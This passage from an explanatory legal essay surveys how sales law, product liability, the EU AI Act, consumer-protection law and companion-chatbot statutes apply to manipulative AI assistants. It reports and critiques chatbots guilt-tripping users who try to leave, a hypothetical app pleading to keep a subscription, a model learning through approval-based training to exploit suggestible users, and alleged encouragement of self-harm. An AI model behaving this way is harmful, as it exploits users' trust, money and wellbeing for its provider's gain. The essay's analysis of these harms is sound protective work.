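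Like Tarsney's standard, the argument doesn't distinguish manipulation from honest mistakes. Both can make an assistant unfit, and sales law gives no reason to think manipulation is worse. People who feel insulted as well as badly served by a manipulative chatbot need a different argument for their complaint about the insult.

Unfitness is a matter of degree, but a legal claim must meet a threshold. Section 35 requires content to be *reasonably* fit, and a court might forgive an otherwise good assistant for an occasional manipulative remark. But an assistant could treat most users well and exploit the most suggestible, as the model trained by Williams and colleagues did. Its average performance may look excellent. Each customer has her own contract, though, just as a leaking kettle is still faulty when the other 49 in the batch are fine. A provider would therefore have trouble defending itself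 with average satisfaction scores.

### A budgeting companion that pleads

Suppose a company sells a budgeting companion called Penny for £6 a month. Before taking any money, the app asks new customers about their goals. Maya types that she wants to cut her spending and clear a £900 credit card debt, and Penny replies with a plan.

Eight months later the debt is gone. Maya goes through her subscriptions looking for savings and tells Penny she would like to cancel. It replies, "After everything we've been through? Please don't give up on me. I'd worry about you." She feels ungrateful and keeps the app for another five months, at a cost of £30, though she hardly opens it.

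Her claim based on ordinary purpose is arguable at best. Budgeting apps are supposed to help people control their spending, and Penny did so for eight months. The company would say that a reasonable person would be satisfied with such an app, even if she found its farewell embarrassing. Maya could answer that the app worked against her on the only spending decision where its maker had a stake.

The claim based on her particular purpose is stronger. She told the company before she paid that she wanted to cut her spending, and she relied on the app to help her do it. EU law requires that the company accepted this purpose, and the plan the app gave her is good evidence that it did. An unused subscription is the kind of spending she wanted to cut. The company can object that she was free to cancel at any time, and a court might agree that she should have insisted. But a product can fail to serve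 its purpose even if a more determined customer would have managed without its help.

Her position would be weaker in the United States, where a court might well treat Penny as a service and the company's terms would probably exclude the warranties. In New Zealand, the company couldn't exclude the guarantees, and a court would consider what a reasonable customer would think if she knew the app pleaded with everyone who tried to leave.

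Maya would gain little by winning. According to *The Consumer Rights Act*, a guide for businesses in Northern Ireland, a British customer must usually first ask for a repair or a replacement. Here the repair would be to remove the plea, which would help other customers more than any other remedy. If that failed, Maya could ask for some of her money back, but few people would go to court over £30.

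Small changes to the story affect the result:

- If Penny had replied, "You've cleared £900 since January. I cost £72 a year. Shall I cancel?", Maya might still have stayed, but for a reason she could weigh. The app would have been fit for its purpose.
- If she had used a free version, she would have had no claim in Britain under the rules on digital content.
- If she had first mentioned her goal in the third month, she would probably have had to rely on the app's ordinary purpose.
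- If she had said at the start, "Don't let me abandon this plan, however much I moan", Penny could have pressed her to keep paying off the debt. It still couldn't have used that request to keep her subscribed after she had paid the debt off.

### Six criteria

Existing law provides three of the six criteria for a conversational product. The other three are proposals that would extend the standard to what users say after buying the product and to the moment when they want to leave.

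| Criterion | Status | Does Penny meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| It serves the ordinary purposes of products of its kind | Law, though in the US only for goods | Mostly |
| It serves a particular purpose that the buyer declared in time | Law, if the trader accepted the purpose (EU) or the buyer reasonably relied on the seller (UK, US, New Zealand) | Not when she tries to cancel |
| It matches what the provider said about it | Law, with the same limit in the US | Depends on the advertising |
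| It serves goals that the user states later, in conversation | Proposal | No |
| It applies only pressure that the user has asked for and can call off | Proposal | No |
| It helps users who want to leave as readily as those who want to stay | Proposal | No |

The fourth criterion would make the most difference, because conversation is how people tell these products what they want. It is also the hardest to apply. A smoker may ask on Monday for help quitting and on Friday for the nearest tobacconist, and both are goals he has stated. A sensible version of the criterion would let the assistant remind him of Monday's request and then answer Friday's question. He is entitled to change his mind, and the reminder gives him a reason he can consider.

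The last criterion still allows a provider to make its case to a user who wants to cancel. A fair summary of what she would lose is helpful, especially if she has forgotten that her records will disappear. Turning any of the proposals into something engineers could check would require technical standards.

### When a product is unsafe

Maya's app wasted her money but didn't injure her. When a product does injure someone, the more important question is whether it has a *defect*, which product liability law defines as a failure to provide the safety people are entitled to expect. The two standards overlap, since safety is one aspect of satisfactory quality under the British Act, but they differ in who can sue. In the 1903 hot-water bottle case, the scalded wife had no contract with the chemist because her husband had bought the bottle. Product liability lets an injured person claim from the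 manufacturer without having bought anything, so it can protect free users and bereaved families.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, and includes software that a business supplies free of charge. Claimants don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A chatbot already on the market generally stays under the 1985 rules, but if its provider substantially modifies it with an update, the new rules apply from then on.

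To decide whether a product is defective, a court must consider how the manufacturer presents it, how people can be expected to use it, and how its ability to learn affects its safety. The needs of its intended users also count, so a companion for lonely teenagers would have to meet their needs rather than those of an average adult. A court can presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer withholds relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose. This matters for chatbots because the provider holds the records of what it rewarded in training and what it knew about the results.

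The directive compensates people for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, but not for purely financial losses. Maya's £30 would not qualify, and neither would a few sleepless nights. The directive also does not treat information as a product. Its recitals, which explain its purpose, exclude the content of media files and e-books. A provider might argue that its chatbot's replies are also information. The injured user would answer that her complaint is about the software that generates them. No court has yet had to decide this question under the new rules.

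### Garcia and Raine

American courts have begun to face the same difficulty. In most states, a manufacturer is strictly liable for injuries caused by a defective product, meaning that the injured person needn't prove carelessness. This rule doesn't cover services, and *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from the University of Minnesota, reports that courts have typically viewed software as a service. If a chatbot is a product, it falls under a well-developed body of law that some people consider highly punitive, according to slides from George Mason University (2026).

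In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's owner, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. She alleged that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide because of long and intimate conversations with the app's chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims arose from defects in the app itself rather than from ideas or expressions within it.

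The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents families in such cases, concludes from the ruling that the app is a product and that the US constitution's protection of free speech doesn't cover its replies. The second conclusion goes too far, because the judge only declined to hold, at that early stage, that the replies were protected speech.

The distinction between an app and its expressions is hard to apply to complaints about manipulation. A missing age check is clearly part of the app's design. "Please don't leave me" is an expression, but it may appear because the company chose to train the model on how long people stay, which is a design decision. A claimant would therefore do better to challenge what the company rewarded, tested and ignored than a particular sentence.

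*Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the parties in Garcia's case have settled, so no higher court will resolve the point there. The 2025 ruling is one trial judge's decision, made before anyone had proved anything, and other courts needn't follow it. Character.AI entered bankruptcy proceedings in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer. This matters because liability only helps injured people if the company, its insurer or a wealthier partner can pay.

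The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. The Raines argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. They also allege that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. On the day they sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve.

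California law gives the Raines two ways to show that a design is defective. One is that the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The other is that the design's risks outweigh its benefits, which the manufacturer has to disprove once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury. The allegation about copyright is relevant to the second test, because it is easier to argue that a company should have used a safer design if it had already built most of it. The first test is less certain for products this new, since many people have no settled idea of how safe a chatbot should be.

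Raine is now part of a much larger group of cases. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the court coordinated twelve lawsuits in February 2026. The alleged defects include ChatGPT's "sycophantic design". The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that there were 33 lawsuits by 1 December. The families argue that OpenAI's design choices put emotional intimacy before safety. OpenAI argues that product liability doesn't apply because ChatGPT is a service, and this is still a central question in the litigation.

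The families' case doesn't depend entirely on ChatGPT being a product. A negligence claim can succeed over a service too, but they would have to prove that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. Either way, they must also show that ChatGPT contributed to each death, which is difficult when the person was already in despair. Public authorities can avoid some of these problems by suing under consumer-protection law, as eight US states did in October 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

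### Dependence as a defect

Most of these lawsuits concern deaths and severe mental breakdowns. The legal scholar Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero has made a broader proposal to treat the emotional dependence that a companion app induces as a defect in the app. The focus would be on how the product works over months, so a claimant wouldn't have to find one disastrous message.

Social media provides a partial precedent. In March 2026, a Californian jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes. However, the jury based its verdict on negligence, and the blog argues that such features should count as products, which shows that the point is not settled.

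The proposal needs a narrow definition of dependence, because attachment to a companion app can be harmless. A workable definition would require that people function worse, for example by losing sleep or withdrawing from friends, and that the app's design helped cause this. The design's role is hard to prove, because people who are already lonely may use these apps more.

Even then, a claimant would have to prove damage as well as a defect. A car with weak brakes is defective before it hits anything, but nobody can claim for an injury until it causes one. Likewise, a court might accept that an app tends to make people dependent and still require each claimant to show harm that the law recognises. Under the new European directive, that would mean a recognised psychological condition, and prolonged unhappiness would not be enough.

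The proposal is most convincing for features that do little for the user. Warmth, memory and humour may increase attachment, but they are also what people enjoy about a companion, so a court weighing risks against benefits would have to count that enjoyment. Pleading with users to stay every time they say goodbye is much harder to justify. Flourish's companion does not do this, so other providers would find it hard to argue that a safer design was impossible.

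## What consumer and AI law forbids

Consumer law regulates how companies behave as well as what they sell. A shop that invents a closing-down sale to sell mattresses breaks the law even if the mattresses are excellent. Similarly, a regulator can act against a chatbot's provider even if the chatbot works well and has injured nobody. In the European Union, a separate law on AI also bans some kinds of manipulation.

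### The ban in the EU's AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, from the same month, explains how the European Commission interprets the article. The guidelines aren't binding, but the law firm Paul Weiss thinks authorities and courts will probably find them persuasive (*European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*).

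Article 5(1)(a) prohibits manipulation only if four conditions hold together.

1. A company places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The aim or the effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially. The technique must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, and lead to a decision that the person would not otherwise have made.
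4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the distortion and the harm.

In its guidelines, the Commission interprets "purposefully" to include systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". One example is a system that learns manipulative techniques because they earn good ratings in training, as happened in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. A provider can avoid the ban if the manipulation was merely incidental and it had taken appropriate precautions. Whether the ban applies therefore depends on what the system does and what the provider did to prevent manipulation, so there is no need to settle whether machines have intentions.

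According to the Act's recitals, the ban also covers influence that people recognize but can't resist. An open guilt trip can therefore fall under the ban, although Susser and colleagues would not call it manipulation, since it isn't hidden.

Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. It applies when a system exploits that vulnerability, distorts behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm, whatever technique the system uses. Mondaq's *Boundaries of AI* gives the example of a system that targets people in low-income areas with advertisements for predatory financial products.

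### A plea and a sales pitch under Article 5

Two earlier examples show how much the fourth condition matters. In one, a companion app tells an adult who is leaving to meet friends, "I'll be lonely here without you." In the other, a bank's chatbot recommends a fund to a woman with £5,000 to invest, without mentioning that the fund pays the bank a commission.

| Condition | The companion's plea | The bank's recommendation |
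|---|---|---|
| Forbidden technique | Probably, since it exploits guilt | Probably, since it misleads her about whose interests it serves |
| Distorted behaviour | Doubtful if she stays for another minute, likelier if she cancels her evening | Yes, if she would have chosen the other fund |
| Significant harm | Not from one goodbye | Only if the fund costs her a lot |

The bank could argue that its chatbot only persuaded her. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the guidelines allow "lawful persuasion", which may appeal to emotions as well as reason but must explain the system's objectives. The bank's chatbot hid its objective, so this defence should fail. A better defence is that the harm was too small. If the recommended fund charges half a percentage point more a year, she loses about £50 over two years, which hardly anyone would call significant. The result might be different if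 the chatbot had steered her whole pension into a risky fund shortly before she retired.

The plea is even less likely to meet the fourth condition. In the experiment by De Freitas and his colleagues, such pleas kept people less than half a minute longer than a neutral farewell did, and nobody suffers significant harm in that time. The recitals also count harm that builds up over time, so a regulator could consider a year of pleas together, but it would have to show that they had contributed to something serious, such as a breakdown or a user's withdrawal from everyone she knew.

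### Whether the threshold is too high

*Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report that Sciences Po law students produced with the European consumer organisation BEUC, objects that the harm threshold in effect permits manipulation up to a certain level. The report accepts that psychological harm can count, along with physical, financial and economic harm. But judging by the Commission's examples, a companion falls under the ban only when it causes dependence or addiction that could lead people to hurt themselves or others. The report also points out that loneliness and grief are not on the list in Article 5(1)(b), although lonely people are an obvious market for companion apps.

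BEUC goes further and claims that companion apps already break Article 5(1)(a) by design, but its evidence doesn't establish this. Students tested three apps over six weeks by playing one invented user on each, in conversations of about half an hour. They found many features that could encourage attachment, but they couldn't show that anyone suffered significant harm, because the users were invented.

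A deeper criticism is that the ban's third condition assumes a person would have made an informed decision if the technique had not interfered. That fits the bank's customer, who wanted a good fund and got a worse one. It fits a companion app badly, because weeks of conversation can change what the user wants, as they did in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. If someone in that trial later chose to spend every evening with an app, there might be no decision she "would otherwise have made" to compare with that choice, only the preferences she had before she downloaded it.

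The Commission thinks authorities should interpret these bans narrowly, because breaking them interferes most with other people's freedoms and brings the largest fines. The size of the fines is also a reason for a high threshold, since without the harm condition the article would cover much conduct that nobody wants to punish so heavily. For example, an advertisement that uses AI to choose the most appetising picture of a pizza also exploits a weakness, and some people who see it will order a pizza they would not otherwise have bought, but threatening the pizzeria's software supplier with a €35 million fine would be clearly disproportionate.

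This is a good argument for a threshold in Article 5, but it depends on another law covering manipulation below that threshold. In Europe, that is mainly the law on unfair commercial practices.

### Unfair commercial practices

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005) covers practices before, during and after a transaction, according to the explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace the directive. It applies to any trader that targets consumers in the EU, wherever the trader is based.

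The directive prohibits misleading and aggressive practices and blacklists some practices as always unfair. A practice is generally unlawful if it is likely to make the average consumer take a *transactional decision*, such as whether to buy, pay or cancel, that she would not otherwise have taken. The directive does not require significant harm, so a loss of £50 does not rule out a case against the bank. A trader also misleads consumers if it hides the commercial intent of what it tells them and that intent isn't apparent from the context, as the chatbot did.

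The plea is harder to classify. A practice is aggressive if it significantly impairs people's freedom of choice through harassment, coercion or "undue influence", which means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure. A provider could argue that a chatbot has no power over a user who can close the app, but a regulator could reply that a companion chatbot that has been told the user's fears, and that she consults every evening, has more power over her than most salesmen do.

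The blacklist forbids traders to tell consumers explicitly that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk if they don't buy. A companion chatbot that says "they'll delete me if you don't renew" makes much the same appeal. But the rule was meant for human sellers, and a chatbot has no livelihood, so a court would have to decide whether to extend it to chatbots.

It also matters whether the user is making a transactional decision. Cancelling a subscription plainly is one, but staying in a free chat for another ten minutes is less obviously so. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes a reading of the directive under which continuing to use a service counts. The Digital Fairness Act would write this reading into the law.

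Britain's rules on unfair practices, in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, are similar to the EU's and came into force in April 2025. The Competition and Markets Authority can now fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without first going to court.

In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choices. The bank's hidden commission would probably count as deceptive. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. The plea probably wouldn't count as unfair, since the injury is slight and the user can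 leave.

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test their chatbots and make money from them, but did not accuse them of wrongdoing.

### The average consumer

Most of these rules depend on how a practice would affect a hypothetical person. In the EU and Britain, this is the *average consumer*, who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. Under this standard, a company is not liable for every misunderstanding by an unusually gullible customer. BEUC objects that the standard does not account for the imbalance of power between platforms and their users.

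In a 2024 case about the Italian lender Compass Banca, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair the average consumer's decisions. It also held that a lender doesn't act unfairly merely by offering a loan and an unrelated insurance policy at the same time. A regulator can therefore rely on evidence about how people really behave, but still has to show that the practice takes advantage of that behavior.

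Such evidence exists for covert selling by chatbots. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, most of the readers steered by a chatbot noticed no bias, and there is no reason to think they were careless. If most reasonably observant people miss the sales pitch, a provider can hardly argue that the average consumer would have noticed it.

The evidence on farewells is more favourable to providers, because most people who received a plea to stay soon left anyway. A regulator who wanted to protect the few who stayed much longer would have a stronger case if it showed that they were vulnerable.

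### Children and other vulnerable people

Under the EU directive, a court instead considers a practice's effect on the average member of a vulnerable group if the practice is likely to distort only that group's behaviour and the trader could have foreseen this. The group must be clearly identifiable and particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". A court would therefore judge an app for lonely twelve-year-olds by its effect on an ordinary twelve-year-old. Similarly, the FTC in the United States considers how an ordinary member of a company's target audience would understand its message.

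Some practices aimed at children are illegal whatever their effect. The EU's blacklist bans direct appeals to children to buy something or to get their parents to buy it. A cartoon companion that tells a nine-year-old to ask her mother to buy its new outfit breaks this rule even if the child ignores it.

Vulnerability is harder to establish in adults. The directive lists credulity, which would cover the gullible users whom the model trained by Williams and colleagues exploited, and a provider that trains on user approval should foresee the problem. But the model could also identify suggestible users by traits the directive doesn't list, such as a liking for red, and people who like red are not the kind of clearly identifiable vulnerable group the directive was meant to protect.

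British law is more flexible because it recognises that circumstances can make people vulnerable. A man whose wife died last month may be easy to exploit even if he is neither ill nor credulous. The EU may move in the same direction with its proposed Digital Fairness Act, and Sibony and colleagues welcome the proposal's recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances. But according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the misfortune or circumstance must be "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Ordinary loneliness might not meet that high standard, though a recent bereavement might.

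Protecting children also depends on knowing users' ages. BEUC's testers tried to open accounts as users below the minimum age. Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI refused, but then accepted the same email address with an older age. On Character.AI, this required an extra step, such as clearing the browser's data. Replika blocked the address permanently. When the testers hinted during a chat that they were younger than they had claimed, Replika paused to ask whether they were over 18, while the other two apps continued the chat.

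### The Digital Fairness Act

The Commission published its proposal for the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It is not yet law. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to take positions on it, and it would apply only 12 months after entering into force. According to Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a report on a leaked draft, the German government had objected in October, arguing that the EU should amend its existing directives instead.

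The proposal would turn the 2005 directive into a regulation, which applies in every member state without separate national laws, and would add rules for digital products. Three of its provisions matter most for chatbots.

**Manipulative interfaces.** Article 10 would forbid any trader to run an online interface in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The EU's Digital Services Act already has a similar rule, but it covers only online platforms and leaves out practices that consumer law regulates. The new rule would apply to every company that sells to consumers online. The proposal does not specify whether a chatbot's reply is part of its "interface". A "still leave cruelly" button clearly is, but a plea generated by a model is a less clear case. It would be odd to exclude such pleas, though, when the product consists mostly of conversation.

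**Banned dark patterns.** Ten listed practices would be unfair in all circumstances. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) mentions fake notifications and repeated attempts to get people to reverse a decision. The leaked list also included making it harder to cancel than to sign up, and presenting a refusal as the wrong choice. An app that argues with a customer each time she tries to cancel would probably break the rule on repeated attempts, but Penny, the budgeting companion, might not, because it pleaded only once.

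**Addictive features.** Article 17 lists autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks and certain interactions with AI as features that can encourage compulsive use. Eastmoney describes the AI systems concerned as ones that simulate a relationship to keep people engaged. Companies would mainly have to let users switch such features off. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that this leaves people to protect themselves. The Commission had considered making companies switch the features off by default, but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Of the respondents to its consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred requiring users to opt in.

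An off switch makes sense for autoplay, since users can still watch whatever they choose without it. It is less clear what would remain of a companion app. If the switch removed everything that simulates a relationship, it would remove the product. If it removed only the pleas, teasers and unprompted messages, the user would keep the companion without the pressure, which is presumably what most people would want. Domínguez de Olazábal also warns that companies could use the switch as a defence, claiming that a manipulative feature is lawful because users could have turned it off.

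Fines could reach 6% of worldwide turnover where the Commission enforces the rules itself. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the preferred option in the Commission's own impact assessment included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but the proposal would ban advertising based on profiles only when it targets minors or uses sensitive data, such as information about someone's health or religion.

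That gap matters for chatbots that carry advertisements. *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026) estimates that more than 100 million Europeans use ChatGPT, and cites surveys in which a significant share rely on it for emotional support or relationship advice. Someone who tells a chatbot about her divorce may reveal nothing the law classes as sensitive and still be an excellent target for ads for an expensive dating service.

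A separate proposal, the EU KIDS Act, concerns children. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that these two proposals are the first to use the term "addictive design" in the operative text of EU legislation.

### Laws written for companion chatbots

Some governments have made rules specifically for products that simulate a relationship. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's, known as SB 243, in January 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025.

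| | New York | California (as passed in 2025) | China (December 2025 draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling users that it is AI | At the start of a conversation (at most once a day) and every three hours | If a reasonable person could take it for a human, and always to known minors | Prominently, with further reminders for new or over-dependent users |
| Breaks | No rule | Known minors get a reminder every three hours | Reminder after two hours |
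| Talk of suicide | Provider must have a procedure for detecting it and referring users to crisis services | Provider must have and publish such a procedure | A person must take over the conversation |
| Leaving | No rule | No rule | Provider must not obstruct users who want to leave |
| Who can enforce it | State attorney general | Injured users can sue | Government authorities |

Both American laws exclude ordinary customer-service bots. California defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, so a general assistant with a good memory may count, whatever its provider calls it. An injured user there can claim at least $1,000 for each violation. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day.

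Neither American law directly forbids a companion chatbot from pleading with someone who is leaving. An early version of SB 243 would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, which gambling machines use to keep people playing, but legislators removed this before the bill passed. The final law mostly covers disclosure and suicide, so a provider could comply in full and still have its chatbot respond to goodbyes in the ways De Freitas and his colleagues recorded.

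The Chinese draft addresses the problem much more directly. It would require companion services to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, by button or by keyword. It would also forbid providers from designing services with the goal of replacing users' social lives, controlling their minds or causing dependence. The rule about goals is difficult to enforce when a model learns its behaviour in training. The rule about leaving is easier to enforce because an inspector can ask to leave and check whether the service stops.

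In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act requires that people be told when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The rule has applied since August 2026 and is separate from the ban on manipulation in Article 5. The Commission says a visible label reduces the risk of deception, but a labelled chatbot can still break Article 5 if it misleads people in a way that causes significant harm. For example, a small notice at the top of the screen would probably not be enough if a companion chatbot then told a user that a real person was typing.

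Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series Topic 2*, which predates the proposal, notes that EU consumers have no general right to demand human contact when a company uses a chatbot to serve them. This holds even when they know they are talking to a machine.

### The American states' lawsuits

In October 2026, at least eight US states sued OpenAI under their consumer-protection laws. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI* (2026) reports that seven of them, including Arizona and Idaho, filed on the same day. The states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and has coached people to kill themselves or hurt others. They also say it pretends to be compassionate while preying on teenagers and vulnerable adults. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents or friends what they have told it.

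OpenAI answers that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and is still improving them. In August, before the suits, it introduced a version for teenagers with stronger safeguards on suicide and sexual content. It says that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity. Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children's use of technology, replies that some of the new protections don't work as intended, and doubts that OpenAI knows which of its users are teenagers. In any case, an average would reveal little about the few who confide in the chatbot for hours.

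The states say that OpenAI misled the public about how thoroughly it tests ChatGPT for safety. This is an ordinary claim of deception, which a court could decide by comparing the company's statements with its records. The claim that ChatGPT fakes compassion would be harder to prove, because manipulation is difficult to define and OpenAI could point out that most users know they are talking to software.

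Florida's attorney general has separately sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, thinks whether or not Florida wins, other plaintiffs could use the suit as a model and legislators could use it to identify practices to ban.

Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes passages of the complaint that the state made public in October. The state alleges that in 2025 the app's characters insulted a user who was worried about their weight and advised them to starve, and encouraged self-harm in another who was considering it. The circumstances of these chats are unclear. The complaint doesn't give the users' ages, but the state says some were children. Character.AI has since stopped minors from having open-ended chats and added tools for users in crisis. Oberoi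 tried to reproduce the behaviour but couldn't.

Cruelty of this kind may matter under consumer law if the company had told parents that the app was safe, even though most people would not call it manipulation and it is hard to see how it would help a company keep its customers. Character.AI's bankruptcy complicates the case. In the United States, bankruptcy normally halts private lawsuits but not a state's action to enforce its consumer laws, although the state may have to wait with other creditors for any money.

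State lawsuits can also change products without a final judgment. AsiaOne reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to a settlement with nearly every state, under which it will pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram.

### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution severely limits the government's power to punish speech for what it expresses. In Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Californian ban on selling violent video games to minors, although the state argued that the games harmed them. A provider can argue that a companion chatbot's dialogue deserves the same protection, because users have a right to hear it even if no person wrote it. A law against emotional pleas would also punish speech based on its content, and American courts distrust such laws most.

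This objection is serious, especially for role-play. Nobody thinks the state should edit a scene in a novel where a character begs her lover to stay. An adult who sets up the same scene with a chatbot has a similar claim to be left alone.

The free-speech objection has much less force against most existing consumer law. The Constitution does not protect misleading commercial speech, so a company that lies about its safety tests or conceals a paid recommendation can't use it as a defense. Courts also let governments require sellers to disclose plain facts, within limits, and "this is an AI" is a plain fact. Providers might still challenge a law that made them repeat this notice so often that it spoiled the conversation.

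A companion app's plea to a customer who wants to cancel may be fiction, spoken in a character's voice, but it also helps the company keep her £6 a month. Legislators could avoid much of the difficulty of classifying such pleas by regulating what the app does instead of what it says. For example, they could require the subscription to end as soon as the customer confirms that she wants to cancel, whatever the companion says. That rule would not restrict fiction such as a vampire romance.

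## How designers can guard against manipulation

A rule that a subscription must end as soon as the customer confirms stops a companion's plea from costing her money, but by then she has already read the plea. The company could have prevented the plea earlier, when it decided what the product was for, what training would reward and which tests a new version had to pass before release. Suppose the makers of Penny, the budgeting companion that begged Maya not to cancel, now want a version that doesn't plead with customers to stay.

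### Setting the goals

In 1999, Daniel Berdichevsky and Erik Neuenschwander proposed a golden rule that creators of persuasive technology should try to persuade people only of things they themselves would willingly be persuaded of. Penny's makers could apply the rule by imagining that they cancel a gym membership and get a message about how hurt the gym is. The rule works least well when designers differ from their users. An engineer with plenty of friends may find the gym's message funny and conclude it is harmless.

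Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander also wanted creators to disclose their motives, methods and intended outcomes, unless disclosure would significantly undermine an otherwise ethical goal. That exception could excuse a lot, including the fitness coach's imaginary rival, but their separate principle against misinforming people rules out the rival.

A group of British researchers drew up five principles of robotics in 2010. The fourth is that makers should not design robots deceptively to exploit vulnerable users, and should make it clear that a robot is a machine. In their commentary, the researchers accept that a robot pet can comfort people, but warn that once an owner is attached to the toy, the manufacturer could claim that it has needs or feelings to get more money from her. That is very close to what Penny did. But Maya always knew that Penny was software, so making this clearer would not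 have helped her much.

IEEE 7014-2024, a voluntary engineering standard, sets out ethical considerations and practices for designing and using systems with "emulated empathy", meaning systems that detect, respond to or simulate emotions. A team that follows such a standard has to discuss these considerations and write down its decisions, which is useful, but the team can still make bad decisions.

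A principle is useful to engineers only if it becomes a requirement that someone can check. Klenk points out that the requirement depends on how the team defines manipulation. He imagines a digital health assistant that looks at a user's recent purchases and writes, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal". A team that defines manipulation as hidden influence might add a note explaining where the message came from, while a team that defines it as pressure would delete the message.

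Penny's makers could set a rule for cancellations without first choosing a definition of manipulation. Under such a rule, when a customer asks to cancel, Penny may state facts about the customer's goals and account once, may not mention feelings of its own, and must then let the customer cancel. This would be acceptable under most of the competing definitions, and a tester can check it in a few minutes.

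### Choosing what to reward

A model trained on approval or time spent will tend to learn whatever increases them, so Penny's makers need to reward something else. They could reward progress towards the customer's stated goal. If Maya wants to clear a debt, the company could score conversations by whether the debt went down. This is much closer to what she is paying for, but debts fall slowly and for many reasons, such as a pay rise, so the signal is weak. A model could also learn to bully people into saving. The company might detect this with a second measure, such as asking customers a month later whether they are glad they took the advice. Neither measure would detect influence that customers never notice and that doesn't harm their finances.

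In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, review what else developers can do. They concentrate on process harm, and give priority to deception and to tactics such as gaslighting (making people doubt their own sense of reality). They rank human-like behaviour as a medium risk and personalisation as a lower one, because personalisation can be harmless, as when a system tells a hurried traveller that the train is faster.

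| Measure | How it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The developer tells the model to avoid certain tactics or to write like a neutral reporter | The effect is fragile, and it is hard to find out why an instruction didn't work |
| Classifiers | A second model learns from labelled examples to detect a tactic, then blocks such replies or lowers their score in training | People who want manipulative output can get round the simpler versions |
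| Human ratings | Raters mark manipulative replies down | Raters may not notice the manipulation, or may like it |
| AI-assisted oversight | Other models criticise a reply to help the raters judge it | It only helps if the critics notice more than the raters do |
| Interpretability | Researchers look inside the model for patterns that accompany deception | Large models are too complex for this to be dependable yet |

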